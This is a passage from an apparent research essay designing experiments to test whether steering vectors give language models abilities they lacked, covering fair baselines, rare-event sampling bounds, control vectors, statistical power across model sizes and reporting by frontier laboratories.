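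An experimenter could take the vector from the early checkpoint's own activations, take it from a later checkpoint, or train it on correct answers. A vector from a later checkpoint adds something the early checkpoint has not yet learned, so the experimenter should report those results separately. The later checkpoint should also come from the same training run. Marosi and Antal took the weight change that taught one chess checkpoint to respond to checks and added it to other checkpoints. The change worked at later checkpoints of the same run and less well at earlier ones, but it did not help a model trained from a different random start.

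In the closest existing experiment, She and colleagues steered checkpoints towards anger. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, which may have taught it something new or brought out something it could already do. A new test should steer the original checkpoints, using prompts that a base model can complete.

Prompts worked before steering in the anger experiment, but *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports the reverse for an image generator. Changing the model's internal representations made it draw small blue objects well before ordinary prompts did. But exaggerated prompts worked about as early as the internal changes, so testing only ordinary prompts would have made the intervention look uniquely powerful.

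### A fair baseline

The unsteered model should get as much help as the steered one. If the experimenter tries 200 combinations of steering layer and strength, the unsteered model should get a comparable search over prompts. It should also have the same limits on tokens, tools and attempts. Both searches should use the same set of problems, and the final comparison should use a different set.

A steering vector made from worked examples needs two baselines, because the examples can supply the missing information. The "closed-book" prompt describes the task without explaining the missing skill, while the "open-book" prompt also includes the examples used to make the vector, or as many as fit. If steering beats the closed-book prompt but only matches the open-book one, the vector may just be another way to deliver the examples. If steering beats both, the case for a new ability is much stronger.

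The experimenter then has to draw many samples. If all n of them fail, setting the chance of that, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 gives the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n samples contain no success, the base rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 30,000 samples, that bound is 1 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

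If the experimenter spreads 30,000 samples over 300 problems and none succeeds, this rule's bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the average success rate across the problems. Each problem has had only 100 tries, so its own success rate could still be as high as 3%. The experimenter can draw 30,000 samples for each problem instead, but with many problems, some whose success rates exceed the bound will still show no successes by luck. To apply the bound to 200 problems at once with 95% confidence, the experimenter needs about 83,000 samples for each.

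That is almost 17 million samples, which is manageable for small models but takes a lot of compute for large ones. Xun and colleagues drew a billion short samples from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues could help find rare successes with fewer samples, but its estimates can be too low, so it cannot replace ordinary sampling for showing that there are no successes.

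The answers also need a reliable automatic check. A judge model that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 incorrect answers would count about 30 of 30,000 failed attempts as successes.

### A budget for the vector

A trained vector can contain a message, so the experimenter has to limit and record what goes into it. Without a limit, larger models get larger vectors. One vector has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, and one vector per layer brings the totals to 9,216 and 131,072. To compare sizes fairly, an experimenter could build every vector from the same number of fixed random directions, say 500, and train only how much of each to use. A second run without the limit would show whether the limit caused any failures.

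The experiment's report should also state how many examples the vector was fitted on and who wrote the answers. For an invented language, the prompt could define the words for both the steered and unsteered models. The vector would then only have to supply the grammar, and the test could use words that weren't in the vector's training examples.

Marosi and Antal used a control that would show how much the model's weights contribute. They trained models on the real rule for answering checks and on a scrambled version that swapped the moves according to a fixed scheme. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same amount of training for both rules. Partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training for the scrambled rule as for the real one. When only a small part of the network could change, which is closer to steering, they needed 10 to 66 times as much.

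A steering experiment could fit one vector to a real skill and another of the same size to a scrambled version of that skill. If both work equally well, the rule probably came from the training examples, and the weights only helped carry it out. If only the vector for the real skill works, the model probably already had something specific to that skill.

The test problems should also include different forms of each skill. When one chess model learned to answer checks by knights, its probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. But it fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on positions where the only legal reply was to block the check, which is impossible against a knight. Testing only knight checks would have suggested that the model had learned to answer checks in general.

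### Strength and control vectors

The experimenter should set strengths and choose operating points as Wu and colleagues did in their audit, relative to the residual stream and on problems left out of the final test. Raj compared each chosen setting with three kinds of control vector:

- a random vector of the same length
- a vector made after shuffling the labels of the positive and negative examples
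- a vector scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, measured as KL divergence

Random vectors alone are too weak a control. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) replayed 960 interventions in Qwen3-14B and found that random directions were all nearly at right angles to the target vector. Comparing the target with directions so unlike it provides little evidence about whether the exact direction matters.

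Shuffled vectors can have the opposite problem of staying too similar to the target vector. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the differences that make up a contrastive vector before combining them. About a quarter of the results still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the target, and every one that outperformed the target's average effect had a similarity above 0.80. If all the differences share one direction, some of that direction remains unless exactly half of them are reversed, and scaling the result back to full length strengthens what remains. Experimenters should therefore reverse exactly half and report how similar each control is to the target.

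In frontier models that can detect steering, a random vector would also show how much of an effect comes from that detection alone.

### How many concepts and models

It takes much more data to show that steering changes with size than to show that it works. In the Qwen3 part of the audit, the 95% interval for the slope (−0.11 to +0.73 per doubling of model size) implies a standard error of

0.84 / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.21

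If the true slope were the audit's estimate of 0.31, a study with a standard error of 0.21 would detect it only about 30% of the time. The usual target is 80%, which requires the slope to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the error would have to fall to 0.31 / 2.8, or about 0.11. If the error comes mainly from differences between concepts, it shrinks with the square root of the number of concepts, so the study would need (0.21 / 0.11)² times as many. With unrounded values, that is about 3.7 times as many, or 90 concepts instead of 24.

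But models of the same size also differ from one another, and adding concepts doesn't reduce that variation. A simple approximation is

SE² = (τ² + σ²/C) / S

Here SE is the standard error of the slope, C is the number of concepts, and σ measures how much individual concepts vary within a model. τ measures how far models fall from the trend for reasons other than size. S measures the spread of model sizes and is the sum of the squared differences between each model's log₂ size and the average log₂ size.

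The five Qwen3 models in the audit have an S of 13 and fall about 4.5 from their trend line. The choice of concepts explains only about 0.8 of the 4.5, so nearly all of it is τ. Even with unlimited concepts, the standard error would be about 4.5 / √13, or 1.25. Reducing it to 0.11 would take more than 600 models like these over the same range of sizes.

Adding more unrelated models therefore won't work. It would be better to use models that share their training data, which should reduce τ. Repeated training runs would show how large τ remains. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With all 50 models, S would be about 147. If τ were still 4.5, the standard error would be 0.37. To reach 0.11, τ would have to fall to about 1.3.

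These models are too small for many interesting skills. Liu and colleagues left out all Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they did so badly on the tasks. Researchers could use the small models to estimate τ and the larger ones, up to 12 billion parameters, to look for a trend.

One new ability that other groups can reproduce is enough to refute the claim that steering never adds abilities, so this part of the test does not need a trend across model sizes. Failures are less conclusive. If steering vectors fail on all 30 missing skills in a test, their success rate on similar skills could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

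### What each result would mean

The table uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for an ability the model already has.

| Reading | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it | Sizes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None needed, since it is true by definition | None possible | None |
| Representation | Trained vectors start to work only at checkpoints where a probe can already find the concept | A vector works on new problems at a checkpoint where a strong probe finds nothing | One size can refute it; support needs the full Pythia range |
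| Output | Every skill that steering produces also appears in closed-book samples, at 1 in 10,000 or more | A steered model often shows a skill that the unsteered model shows less than once in 10,000 samples under every closed-book prompt tried | One size can refute it, most cheaply below 1 billion parameters; support needs small and large models |
| Performance | Many samples or an open-book prompt solve every problem that steering solves | Steering reliably solves problems that neither can solve | A refutation below 1 billion parameters leaves frontier models open; support there needs tests on those models |

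The representation row tests the prediction in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* about concepts that a probe cannot find. A probe can miss a concept that the model represents, so experimenters should first confirm that the probe can find the same concept at a later checkpoint or in an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

If vectors added skills to small models but not to large ones, the large models might already have those skills, or their vectors might be worse. The baseline would show whether the large models already had the skills, and testing the vectors on skills that every model has would show whether the vectors were worse. If vectors added skills only to large models, those models might be better at using information stored in a vector. In that case, we would expect the scrambled skills to be easier to add to large models too.

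### What a frontier laboratory could publish

A frontier laboratory could run most of this test without releasing any weights, because it can search its own training data for leaks and steer its own checkpoints. It could test its strongest model with invented languages and with events after its training cutoff. It could also train a series of smaller models on data with a harmless topic removed, to see how the results change with size below the frontier.

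For each problem, the laboratory could publish the prompts, the number of samples and the number of successes, with and without steering. The unsteered results are essential, because some of Anthropic's published results compare only two steered conditions. The laboratory could also report the limits on tokens and tools, the steered layer as a fraction of the model's depth, and the steering strength relative to the residual stream. It could state how many parameters it fitted and on what data, and give the results for every control vector. It could keep the vectors private.

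For harmful behaviours, a laboratory could publish base rates estimated with Angell and colleagues' method. They also found that estimates from one set of questions can predict the average and worst-case rates on new ones, so the laboratory could also report predicted rates for questions it hasn't tested.

Outside researchers could write the invented languages and keep the test problems secret until the laboratory had fixed its prompts, vectors and operating points. They could then send the problems and score the answers themselves. The researchers would not need access to the model's activations, and the laboratory could not tune its vectors to the test.
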